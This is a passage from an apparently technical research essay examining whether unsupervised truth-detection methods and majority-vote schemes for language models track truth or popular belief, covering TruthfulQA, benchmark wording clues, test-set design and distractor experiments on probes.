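This works only if the informed voters know both the truth and what other people will say. Suppose they knew about Harrisburg but expected almost everyone else to know too, and predicted that only 5% would say "yes". The average prediction would fall to 77%, and the rule would wrongly pick "yes". The rule should handle popular misconceptions fairly well when the voters are people, because someone who knows that shaving does not thicken hair has probably also heard the myth.

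Asking voters how confident they are is not enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary cases in which the votes and confidence levels are identical but the correct answers differ:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| People who say it is the capital | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" votes to expect if it is the capital | 95% | 67% |
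| "Yes" votes to expect if it is not | 67% | 17% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

No rule that uses only the first three rows can get both cases right. Voters' predictions solve the problem because voters who are unsure which situation they are in predict a share between the two expected shares. For Philadelphia, they predict between 67% and 95%, so the actual 67% is lower than predicted. For Columbia, they predict between 17% and 67%, so the actual 67% is higher than predicted.

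The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004, uses the same idea to reward voters for answering honestly. Part of each voter's score is

log (actual share of the voter's answer / predicted share of that answer).

With the average predictions in the 80–20 example, a "no" scores log(0.20 / 0.08) ≈ 0.92 and a "yes" scores log(0.80 / 0.92) ≈ −0.14. The full method uses a geometric average of the predictions, which raises the score for "no" to about 1.11 and barely changes the score for "yes". Voters also lose points for inaccurate predictions. The informed voters predicted the 80–20 split exactly and lose nothing, while the uninformed voters lose another 0.14.

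The surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting when people voted on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues note that the rule can find only the best answer given the voters' evidence, which may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

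### How these rules work with language models

Language models may not meet the rule's requirements. Repeated samples from one model draw on the same information, so there may be no informed minority that predicts the others will be wrong. Different models might provide one, but only if some have learned a correction that the others have missed.

When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues applied the surprisingly popular rule to each model's samples, its accuracy was within about 6 percentage points of majority voting on every benchmark, sometimes above and sometimes below. They write in an appendix that the rule produced large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but their detailed results show none. Choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time on that benchmark. This reveals little about the rule, because every method scored far below 50% on those questions and reversing almost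 any of them would have looked successful.

Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, compared several versions of the truth serum with majority voting on 871 code-review items, with four language models voting. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, a statistically significant difference. A smaller test on 150 questions from general-knowledge, science and TruthfulQA benchmarks showed the same pattern.

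The truth serum did better on calibration, which is how closely a method's confidence matches how often it is right. Every version reduced the average calibration error by 21–32% compared with majority voting. Liu attributes this to the method pulling extreme scores towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence but also lowers accuracy somewhat. Liu therefore recommends it for estimating uncertainty, not as a replacement for voting.

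Majority voting can also be underconfident, as *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found in a study covering 39 datasets of human votes as well as votes by language models. Whether it is overconfident or underconfident might depend on the voters, since shared errors make a large majority less trustworthy than it looks. Even a score that is calibrated across a whole benchmark can be badly wrong on a few misconceptions.

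*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that the surprisingly popular rule did worse than majority voting in theory and in simulations. With four simulated voters that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%. But the paper estimated the voters' predictions of one another's answers from how often they agreed across the whole dataset, rather than asking models for predictions. The rule therefore had no information about which particular questions people tend to get wrong, which is the information that makes it work for Philadelphia.

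They had more success with giving better models more weight. If a model is right with probability x on questions with K options, and the models' errors are independent, the best weight for its vote is

log [(K − 1)x / (1 − x)].

In a vote on a two-option question, a model that is right 90% of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as one that is right 60% of the time. Ai and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy from patterns of agreement among the models, without using correct answers. Weighting the votes by these estimates raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, from 89.3% to 90.4%.

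They also picked out the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of these and weighted voting on 24.8%. Weighted voting therefore did better on the kind of question where shared errors matter most, but it still got about three-quarters of them wrong. If most of the models share a misconception, a model that answers correctly will disagree with the others more often, so this way of estimating accuracy could give it less weight.

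### Training a model on its own majority answers

Developers can also use majority answers to train a model. The best-known version is *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL). Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's responses and makes similar ones more probable in future. TTRL works as follows:

1. Sample many responses to a question whose answer is unknown, for example 64.
2. Treat the most common answer as correct.
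3. Reward the responses that gave this answer and adjust the model to make them more probable.
4. Repeat with other questions, and eventually with the same ones again.

Training a model on its own majority answers can turn a small lead into near-certainty. If a model answers 60% of the time that shaving thickens hair, a majority vote over 25 samples will pick that myth about 85% of the time. If training on that answer raises its probability to 70%, the next vote will pick it about 98% of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

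Even so, TTRL often helps. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after training on their own majority answers. The figures show the accuracy of a single response:

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 22.0% → 33.6% | 18.5% → 29.9% | 43.1% → 52.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 50.7% → 62.3% | 40.3% → 57.4% | 74.0% → 79.5% |
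| MMLU-Pro (mathematics questions) | 39.5% → 10.9% | 43.5% → collapsed | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 24.1% → 23.5% | 26.4% → 27.9% | 34.3% → 36.9% |

"Collapsed" means that training broke down before the end. On AMC, all three models improved even though they started out wrong more than half the time, which makes sense if their wrong answers were scattered. The improvement also counts against Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' explanation that voting works in mathematics because software can check the answers, since nothing checked the answers here.

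The two smaller models did badly on MMLU-Pro, where they had to choose from a fixed list of options. Wrong answers are more likely to match when the list is short, which might be part of the reason, but the larger model improved on the same questions. Wang and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers saw improvements even with spurious rewards. Better scores after TTRL therefore don't prove that the model learned anything from the majority answers.

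In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. TTRL raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B. But the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems, and training mostly made them solve these more reliably. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while the models got worse at 21.6%.

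Average accuracy can rise even when a model gets worse on many problems. On MATH-500, Llama's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although it got worse on 53.8% of the problems. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%, probably because it already solved 74.4% of them consistently before training, so the majority answers were usually right.

Wrong answers sometimes overtook correct ones during training. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes held early in training and almost none in the final third. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the model rarely recovered. The simple arithmetic of voting would not predict these reversals, because it treats each question separately, while every training update changes the whole model. Lin and colleagues suggest that learning from hard problems damaged performance on easier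 ones.

Before that happened, the majority answer often changed from one training step to the next. Lin and colleagues used these changes as a warning sign. Their method, TTRL-Guard, gives smaller rewards when the majority answer is unstable, keeps some reward for common minority answers, and often skips problems where one answer has won after a period of competition. It raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 5.1 percentage points over ordinary TTRL across all three models.

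These experiments used mathematics problems. A popular misconception might never trigger the main warning sign, because the common answer could win every vote from the start. TTRL-Guard does slightly reduce the reward when there has never been a competing answer, but it has to do the same for unanimous correct answers.

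## Choosing test questions on which common belief and truth differ

CCS, ICM and majority voting can all score well on ordinary questions by following common belief. To find out whether a method does this, researchers need questions whose most common answer is false.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of which are misconception questions. One method always gives the common answer. Another gives the true answer except for random errors on 5% of questions.

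| Method | All 1,000 questions | 950 ordinary questions | 50 misconception questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the common answer | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the truth with 5% random errors | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The two methods get the same overall score, and they would still do so on a larger benchmark with the same proportions. If only 5 questions in 1,000 were misconception questions, the method that follows common belief would score higher, 99.5% to 95%. Researchers can see which method follows common belief only by scoring the misconception questions separately.

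Fifty questions are enough to tell these two extremes apart, but a real method might give the true answer to some misconception questions and the common answer to others. If it gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 questions and about 4 with 500.

### How choosing the sign afterwards changes the score

Because a CCS or PCA probe does not indicate which end means "true", researchers often report the higher of its two possible accuracies. A probe with accuracy a then gets a reported accuracy of

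max(a, 1 − a).

On ordinary questions this does little harm. On misconception questions it can turn a complete failure into an apparent success. For a probe that always follows common belief, the results would be:

| Share of questions on which common belief is wrong | Actual accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% |
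| 100% | 0% | 100% |

If common belief is wrong on 70% of the questions, a probe that tracks common belief is only 30% accurate, so the researchers flip it and report 70% accuracy. The worst case is a test made up entirely of misconceptions, where the probe gets every question wrong and flipping it produces a perfect score. AUROC has the same problem if researchers pick the direction that maximizes it, as Canavan and colleagues did for their unsupervised probes.

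Picking the better direction also inflates accuracy by chance. A probe that guesses at random on n questions has an average reported accuracy of about 50% + 40%/√n, which is 55.6% for 50 questions and 51.3% for 1,000. Trying the probe on many layers and reporting the best one inflates accuracy further.

A simple solution is to choose the direction on ordinary questions with known answers and keep it for the misconception questions. A probe that follows common belief would then score 0% on the misconceptions, as it should. Alternatively, researchers can choose questions so that common belief is wrong on exactly half of them. A probe that follows common belief would then score 50% in either direction.

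### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known collection of misconception questions. It contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the questions to provoke "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because they are probable in its training text.

They started with questions that they thought some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. After discarding the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, they had 437 left. They used this experience to write another 380 questions, which they did not test on GPT-3 first.

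The benchmark uses a strict standard of literal truth. A claim that holds only within a tradition or belief system, such as one about the personalities of people born under a star sign, counts as false. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

In 2021, the best result came from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful:

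| | Truthful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 21% |
| One human participant | 94% | 87% |

The participant could use the internet, so the 94% measures how well a careful person can find the right answers, not what people commonly believe.

Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

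Lin and colleagues also checked whether the form of the questions could explain this. They changed one to three words in each question to make it an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. Larger models were more truthful on these matched controls, so the misconceptions themselves were probably the cause. Scores changed little when they paraphrased the original questions.

Those results no longer describe current models. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones. Even models that have had only pretraining seem to improve with size. Among the models the post compares, all since replaced by newer ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest and probably close to human performance, although nobody had measured how well people do on the new version. The creators credit much of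 the improvement to the training that chat models receive after pretraining.

TruthfulQA does not record how many people hold each misconception, which is an important gap in a test of common belief. A question could qualify because some people, or GPT-3, would get it wrong, even if most people would get it right. A low score therefore shows that a method accepts myths, but a method could score high and still accept false beliefs that most people hold.

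### What ICM's score shows

Wen and colleagues used TruthfulQA to test ICM, which searches for labels that a model can predict from one another. Each example consisted of a question and one possible answer, which the model had to classify as true or false. They used 2,560 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. The results with Llama 3.1 70B, in 2025, were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 92.0% |
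| Fine-tuning on ICM's labels | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% |
| CCS probe | 63.0% |
| Prompting without examples | about 60% |

ICM's score is close to the highest that could be expected on this benchmark. When Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, the researcher disagreed with the official answer on 7 of them. Some of these disagreements were probably the researcher's mistakes, but a gap of about one percentage point between ICM and the correct labels is still too small to mean much.

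The result is good evidence against the simple claim that unsupervised methods repeat popular myths, because a method that labelled the myths true and the corrections false would have scored far below 50%. ICM also did not benefit from a choice of which group of claims to count as true, because the model itself labels each claim "True" or "False".

The CCS figure is harder to interpret because Wen and colleagues reported the best accuracy across layers and both directions of the probe. An accuracy of 63% could come from a probe that agreed with the truth 63% of the time, or from one that agreed with it 37% of the time before its answers were flipped. The second probe would have agreed with the myths more often than with the truth. The wording of the prompt can also affect the accuracy of unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA, as Farquhar and colleagues found.

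ICM could still have succeeded by following a kind of common belief. Many writers have debunked the famous misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Every question comes with a source that supports the official answers, often a Wikipedia page, so the corrections appear in the kind of text that developers use for pretraining. The correct answer may well be the common one in educated writing. A method that reported what well-informed writers usually say would then do about as well as one that reported the truth.

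Llama 3.1's training text may also have included the benchmark itself, which had been public for years before the model appeared. Wen and colleagues could not inspect that text. They argue that memorization is unlikely to explain the results because the model was right only about 60% of the time without examples, and because they had changed the format of the questions. The first argument is not very strong, because the model reached 92% with correct labels. Its accuracy without examples therefore clearly underestimates the information it contains, which could include memorized answers.

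ICM's rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be true could have helped too. The original benchmark often lists several wordings of the same myth as separate wrong answers, and a labelling can follow the rule by rejecting all of them but not by accepting all of them. The rule can't be the main explanation, because ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without it.

It is also odd that GPT-4o's labels led to worse results than ICM's, since GPT-4o could presumably identify these myths as false. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o labeled each claim separately, whereas ICM compared it with many others. ICM's labels could therefore have reflected patterns in how TruthfulQA's true and false answers are written.

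### Clues in the wording

TruthfulQA's first multiple-choice version was flawed because it paired one correct answer with four or five wrong ones, some of which paraphrased each other. If three options predict bad luck after a broken mirror and the fourth predicts broken glass, a test-taker can guess that the fourth is correct without knowing whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

In response, the benchmark's creators released the version described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Each question now has one correct and one incorrect answer, which they tried to match in format and length. Models' scores on the old and new versions were closely correlated, and nearly all models scored higher on the new one. The creators took both results as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. The correlation is more reassuring than the higher scores, which are weak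 evidence because random guessing gets 50% right with two options and 20% or less with five or six.

However, the answer choices in the new version also contain clues to which one is correct. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer without seeing the question. After training on half of the items, it was right on 83% of the other half.

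Part of that 83% probably reflects knowledge rather than clues in the wording. A model does not need to see a question about mirrors to know that broken glass cannot cause seven years of bad luck. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, avoided this problem by using a classifier that knows nothing about the world. It sees only six features of an answer:

- whether it opens with a negation such as "No"
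- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words or word pieces
- how varied its vocabulary is

The researchers trained the classifier on some of the 790 question pairs in the new version and tested it on the rest. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation was the most useful clue. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones open with a negation. Removing the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5%, and removing both negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592.

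Partly because the correct reply to a question about a myth is often "No", a method could score well above chance on TruthfulQA by preferring sceptical, carefully qualified answers. An unsupervised method could easily find the distinction between these answers and others if it is prominent in the model.

Granite 3.3 8B Instruct had the highest score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026, at 66.9%. The six-feature classifier scored higher without using the questions, but the two figures measure different things because the leaderboard scores models' answers to the questions.

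Namjoo and colleagues then built a cleaner version by repeatedly removing the pair that most strengthened the link between wording and truth, then retraining the classifier. Once the AUROC was low enough, they put back any pairs that did not raise it above the limit. The classifier's accuracy on the final 476 pairs was only 52.2%. Fourteen open models ranked similarly on these pairs and on the full set, with a correlation of 0.915.

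They also tested whether the clues mislead classifiers that have access to a model's activations. With the help of a language model, they wrote 131 new pairs on similar misconceptions and reversed the usual wording. The false answers opened with a negation, hedged and ran longer, while the true answers were plain positive statements. They used correct labels from TruthfulQA to train linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models. Five improved significantly when trained on the cleaned set:

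| Model | Accuracy after training on all 790 pairs | Accuracy after training on the cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |

Random sets of 476 pairs did not bring this improvement. Four of the five classifiers originally scored below 50%, so they were following the wording even when it pointed away from the truth. They learned this even though their training labels were correct, which suggests that unsupervised probes on the same data would be at least as vulnerable. However, the test was designed to mislead the classifiers, and they were weak truth detectors to begin with. On 131 naturally worded factual questions, the nine classifiers trained on the full set were right only 53–68% of the time.

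The six clues cannot fully explain ICM's 90.9% accuracy, because a classifier that uses them is much less accurate even when trained on correct labels. Subtler differences in wording might explain more of it. Neither research team ran ICM on the cleaned pairs or on the pairs with reversed wording, which would be the obvious next experiment.

### Building a better test set

A test needs two separate labels for every claim, one for whether it is true and one for whether most people believe it. This gives four groups. The examples assume that the popular view of each claim is what one would expect:

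| | Most people accept it | Most people reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Cats are mammals | Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles |
| False | Shaving makes hair grow back thicker | Cats are reptiles |

If the four groups are the same size, truth and common belief are uncorrelated. A method that follows truth perfectly then agrees with the truth labels 100% of the time and the belief labels 50% of the time. For a method that follows common belief perfectly, the figures are reversed. Canavan and colleagues used a similar design for the political statements in LIAR, with political stance in place of common belief. They list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient than truth, but none of their datasets tests this directly.

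The most direct way to measure common belief is to ask people. A survey should record what they believe before they look anything up, which TruthfulQA's human test did not do. It could also compare the general public with people who know the subject, since a method's answers might match educated opinion rather than the popular view.

Counting how often the training text asserts each claim would give a measure of popularity closer to what the model has read, but it requires access to that text and a reliable way to tell assertions from corrections. An easier alternative is to use a language model's own probabilities. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier proposal to subtract an answer's probability without context from its probability in context, which should reduce the advantage of answers that are common everywhere.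 Such probabilities may help researchers find candidate questions, but they are less suitable as the final measure because they come from the same kind of system the test is supposed to judge.

*Keeping the form of the questions constant.* The matched controls that Lin and colleagues wrote are a good model for the ordinary group. If a misconception question and its control differ by only a few words, a difference in accuracy is unlikely to come from their length or style. The correct answers also need to be balanced. If "no" is right for 80% of the misconception questions, a method that always answers "no" scores 80%. To balance the answers, researchers can add surprising truths, such as the one about Reno, or reverse the wording of a question, as in "Does shaving leave the thickness of hair unchanged?", where the correct answer is "yes".

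*Removing clues in the wording.* A classifier that sees only the answers can reveal many of the remaining clues. This check is especially important when a language model writes the wrong answers. In HaluEval QA, a benchmark of correct answers and answers invented by a model, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The six-feature classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.973 on this benchmark.

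A test can pass one such check and still contain clues. Other researchers made GoldenSwag by cleaning HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday situations continue. Models prompted with the answers alone did worse on GoldenSwag than on the original. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the answers, it was right 93% of the time on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. Namjoo and colleagues similarly warn that their cleaned set may contain clues that their six features miss.

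Methods from educational testing can also help. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, 2025) recommends guidelines for writing questions, scoring rules that discourage guessing, and item response theory, which statistically estimates properties of each question, such as difficulty. These methods do not remove clues by themselves. Namjoo and colleagues examined 95 TruthfulQA pairs that other researchers had selected with item response theory, and the six features still gave an AUROC of 0.702.

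Researchers can also drop the answer choices. Chandak and colleagues let a model answer in its own words and then have a second model judge whether the response matches a reference answer. On mathematics problems, even a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with a rule-based check, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.26 for multiple choice. This works for methods that produce answers, such as majority voting. Probes score finished statements, so researchers who test them still have to write both answers.

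An unsupervised method can fail on misconception questions because the model itself is mistaken. To check for this, researchers should also train a comparison method on correctly labeled questions, including some about misconceptions. If the comparison method gets 90% of new misconception questions right and the unsupervised one gets 30%, the information was available and the unsupervised method missed it. If both get 30%, researchers learn little about which feature the unsupervised method follows.

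*Reporting the groups separately.* The two accuracies can also give a rough estimate of how much a method relies on common belief. Suppose that it follows common belief on a share c of questions and the truth on the rest, with the same rate of random errors throughout. If A₁ is its accuracy on ordinary questions and A₂ its accuracy on misconception questions, then

c = (A₁ − A₂) / (2A₁ − 1).

A method with accuracies of 95% and 59% would have c = 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4. This estimate is too high if misconception questions are also harder for other reasons. The comparison method trained on correct labels can also be used to check for this.

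### Claims whose consensus changed

Even a balanced set of popular misconceptions cannot separate truth from expert consensus, because experts supply its correct answers. To separate the two, researchers would need claims that experts accepted at the model's training cutoff but have since rejected.

For example, if a model were trained only on text from before 1980, its training data would include many claims that stress and excess acid cause most stomach ulcers. Later research showed that a bacterium causes a large share of them. A method that picked out the bacterial explanation from this model could not have done so by following what the public or most doctors said at the time.

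None of the works discussed here reports a test of this kind. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues came closest when they tested majority voting on questions about future events, but those questions did not concern established views that turned out to be wrong.

A low score on a test based on changed consensus would be hard to interpret. If the training text contained no hint of the later discovery, the model's best estimate would be the old view, and a method that reported it accurate​ly would score badly. The test is informative only for claims that the text already contained evidence for but most writers had not yet accepted, and there may be few of these for any one model. Researchers would also have to make sure that the training data included no text written after the consensus changed, and that the new consensus was firm enough to use as the correct answer.

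A success would therefore be more informative than a failure. An easier test would use claims on which experts changed their minds shortly before the training cutoff. The old view would still be more common in the training text, but the most recent sources would support the new one. This test could show whether a method favors the view repeated more often or the one with better evidence, although a method that just followed the latest expert opinion would also pass.

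## Adding a known distracting feature to see whether the method follows it

Building a set of questions on which truth and common belief differ takes a lot of work. Researchers can learn something much sooner by adding a *distractor*, a feature unrelated to the correct answer, to existing questions. They know which version of the feature each question contains, so they can tell whether the method has followed it.

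### Running the test and reading the scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the method on ordinary questions with known answers and record its accuracy.
2. For each question, toss a coin to decide which of two versions of the feature to add, such as an expert who answers "yes" or one who answers "no".
3. Run the whole method again on the altered questions, including any training or search.
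4. Compare the new results with the correct answers and, separately, with the added feature.

The coin toss makes the feature uncorrelated with the correct answer. If the answers are balanced, a method that follows only the truth will therefore agree with the feature about half the time. With 1,000 questions, that figure would rarely fall outside 47% to 53% by chance.

On about half of the questions, the feature will point to the correct answer, and on the rest it will point to the wrong one. Let a be the method's accuracy on the questions where truth and feature agree, and d its accuracy where they disagree. Its overall agreement with the truth (T) and with the feature (F) is then

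T = (a + d) / 2 and F = (a + 1 − d) / 2.

Adding these gives T + F = a + ½, so the two scores can never total more than 150%. Subtracting them gives T − F = d − ½, so only the questions on which truth and feature disagree show which one the method follows more. Typical results would look like this:

| Agreement with truth | Agreement with feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | The method follows the truth and ignores the feature |
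| 50% | 95% | The method follows the feature |
| 75% | 75% | The method uses both, or different runs follow different ones |
| 50% | 50% | The method found neither |

An average score of 75% against both the truth and the added feature could mean that each training run partly follows both, or that half of the runs follow the truth perfectly and the other half follow the feature perfectly. Researchers therefore need to look at each run separately.

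If both scores are 50%, the method may have followed a third feature that nobody planted, or the changes may have made the questions too confusing for the model. A comparison probe trained on correct answers to the altered questions can show whether the activations still contained information about those answers.

If researchers choose the direction of a CCS or PCA probe by its accuracy, an F of 5% is as bad as an F of 95%, because at 5% the probe is still following the feature, but in reverse.

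A method that follows the added feature does not reliably track truth. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a method does, because the method might still follow a different, more salient distractor.

### Random words

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (11 billion) and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS, the PCA probe and k-means, which sorts the differences within contrast pairs into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS means 50 different sets of starting weights, and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the CCS probe with the lowest loss.

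In the simplest experiment, each contrast pair consisted of two copies of a film review from IMDb, one followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" and the other by a statement that it was "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts for half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half.

All three methods predicted the sentiment well on Chinchilla without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them. The PCA probe and k-means mostly separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead. The CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, split into two groups, and a substantial number identified the added word 100% of the time.

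It may seem odd that CCS could do this. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, and a probe that gave them the same high or low score would have a high consistency loss. But a probe can avoid the loss by combining the added word with the answer:

| End of the text | Score |
|---|---|
| "positive. Shed" | 1 |
| "negative. Shed" | 0 |
| "positive. Banana" | 0 |
| "negative. Banana" | 1 |

The scores in each pair add up to 1, so the loss is zero. The probe classifies every "Shed" review as positive and every "Banana" review as negative. This is the probe from the theorem about arbitrary rules, with the added word as the rule.

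Subtracting the group averages does not help, because the average score is ½ among both the "positive" and "negative" texts. Researchers also could not remove all combinations of this kind, because the correct answer is one of them. A text is right if it calls a good review "positive" or a bad review "negative".

A linear probe can learn such a combination only if the activations encode it along some direction. The theorem does not establish whether real models encode it this way when the feature is meaningless. Chinchilla evidently does, at least for a feature this conspicuous.

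The results varied between datasets. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, Chinchilla's probes behaved roughly as they had on the reviews. On DBpedia, where the task is to pick the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still did well at finding the correct answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the added word. The direction of greatest variation in the DBpedia activations corresponded to the correct answer, and the next greatest to the added word. The same distractor can therefore mislead a method on one dataset but not on another, depending on how prominent the correct answer is in the activations.

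T5-11B gave results similar to Chinchilla's on the reviews and BoolQ, but with lower accuracy. On DBpedia, its unsupervised probes were close to chance with or without the added words, although a probe trained on correct answers could do the task. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words, though some of its CCS probes still learned them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model's additional training made the correct answer easier to recover.

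The comparison probes trained on correct answers worked well in all these experiments, which suggests that the distractors had not destroyed the information. However, the researchers tested those probes on the same data they were trained on. A probe with thousands of weights can partly memorize its training examples, so these figures probably overstate how easy the information was to read. Plots of the activations, which are better evidence, show the reviews grouped mainly by the added word and less clearly by sentiment.

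### A character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more natural distracting feature, since real datasets don't have random words at the end of each text. They wrote a prompt describing Alice, an expert on the sentiment of film reviews, and saying that everyone agreed with her and copied her answers. After each review, they added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The two texts in each contrast pair then ended with "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative".

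On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review badly. The CCS probes no longer split into two groups. The same thing happened in every layer the researchers examined.

A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to make the unsupervised methods mostly follow it on Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL required more emphasis, with additional sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive". With five mentions, the methods mostly followed her opinion on this model too, although the CCS probes were more divided.

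Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have represented Alice's opinion. When Alice thinks a review is positive, the text that ends in "positive" contains the same word twice, while the other contains both "positive" and "negative". A probe that only detected whether the two words matched would get the same score. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having Alice express her view in other words, for example by saying she loved the film.

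The prompt is also ambiguous about the right answer. It states that everyone copies Alice, so a person who goes on to write "I think it is" would probably agree with her. Because the model was trained to predict text, the probes could have found its accurate prediction of what this person would say rather than the sentiment of the review.

The experiment is relevant to common belief because the prompt describes a consensus and the methods recovered it. But the model got that consensus only from a few lines of the prompt, not from its training text.

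### A character who is wrong about companies

In the next experiment, the prompts gave Alice a habit but did not state her opinion about the text in question. The researchers used DBpedia, which has 14 topics, and began every prompt with three examples of Alice choosing between two topics. She was always right in the ordinary version, while in the other she was right except about companies, and the examples included the explanation that she was an anti-capitalist who would give a wrong answer to avoid saying "company".

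This introduction was the same for every question, so no added word revealed Alice's answer. To match her answers, a probe had to use the fact that a text was about a company.

Half of the texts were about companies and half were about the other 13 topics. A probe that followed Alice would get every company text wrong and all the others right, so its overall accuracy would be 50%. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the texts that were not about companies to choose which end of each probe meant "true". Using all the texts might have flipped some of the probes and hidden the pattern.

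On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes followed Alice and gave wrong answers about companies, but they still did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers about companies. However, the activations formed four clusters that a method could have split by either the correct choice or Alice's choice, and accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

The repeated-word explanation does not apply here, but the wording makes the result hard to interpret for another reason. Each test text ended by stating that *Alice says* "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". In the anti-capitalist version, Alice would pick the wrong topic for a company. Probes that matched her answer could therefore have correctly identified which statement about her was true, even though they got the topic wrong. The experiment does show that probes trained on the same data can learn to predict different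 things, depending only on their random starting weights. Someone without the correct answers would not know which kind of probe they had.

The result also did not hold for the other models. The probes on T5-11B had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company, with either version of the prompt. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high with both versions. The researchers suspect that repeating Alice's habit more often might have had an effect, but they did not test this.

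### Changing the wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether a method's results depend on wording when nobody has planted a distractor. They used TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, and three versions of the prompt:

- The *default* version gave a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false.
- The *literal* version began with an instruction to interpret the question literally and to research the answer carefully, "without falling prey to any common myths".
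- The *professor* version presented the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith.

On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the literal and professor prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. The literal prompt helped without mentioning Professor Smith, so the character was probably not the reason for the improvement. The pattern was less clear on the other models. Accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance, and the clearest difference on T5-FLAN-XXL was that k-means did better with the professor prompt.

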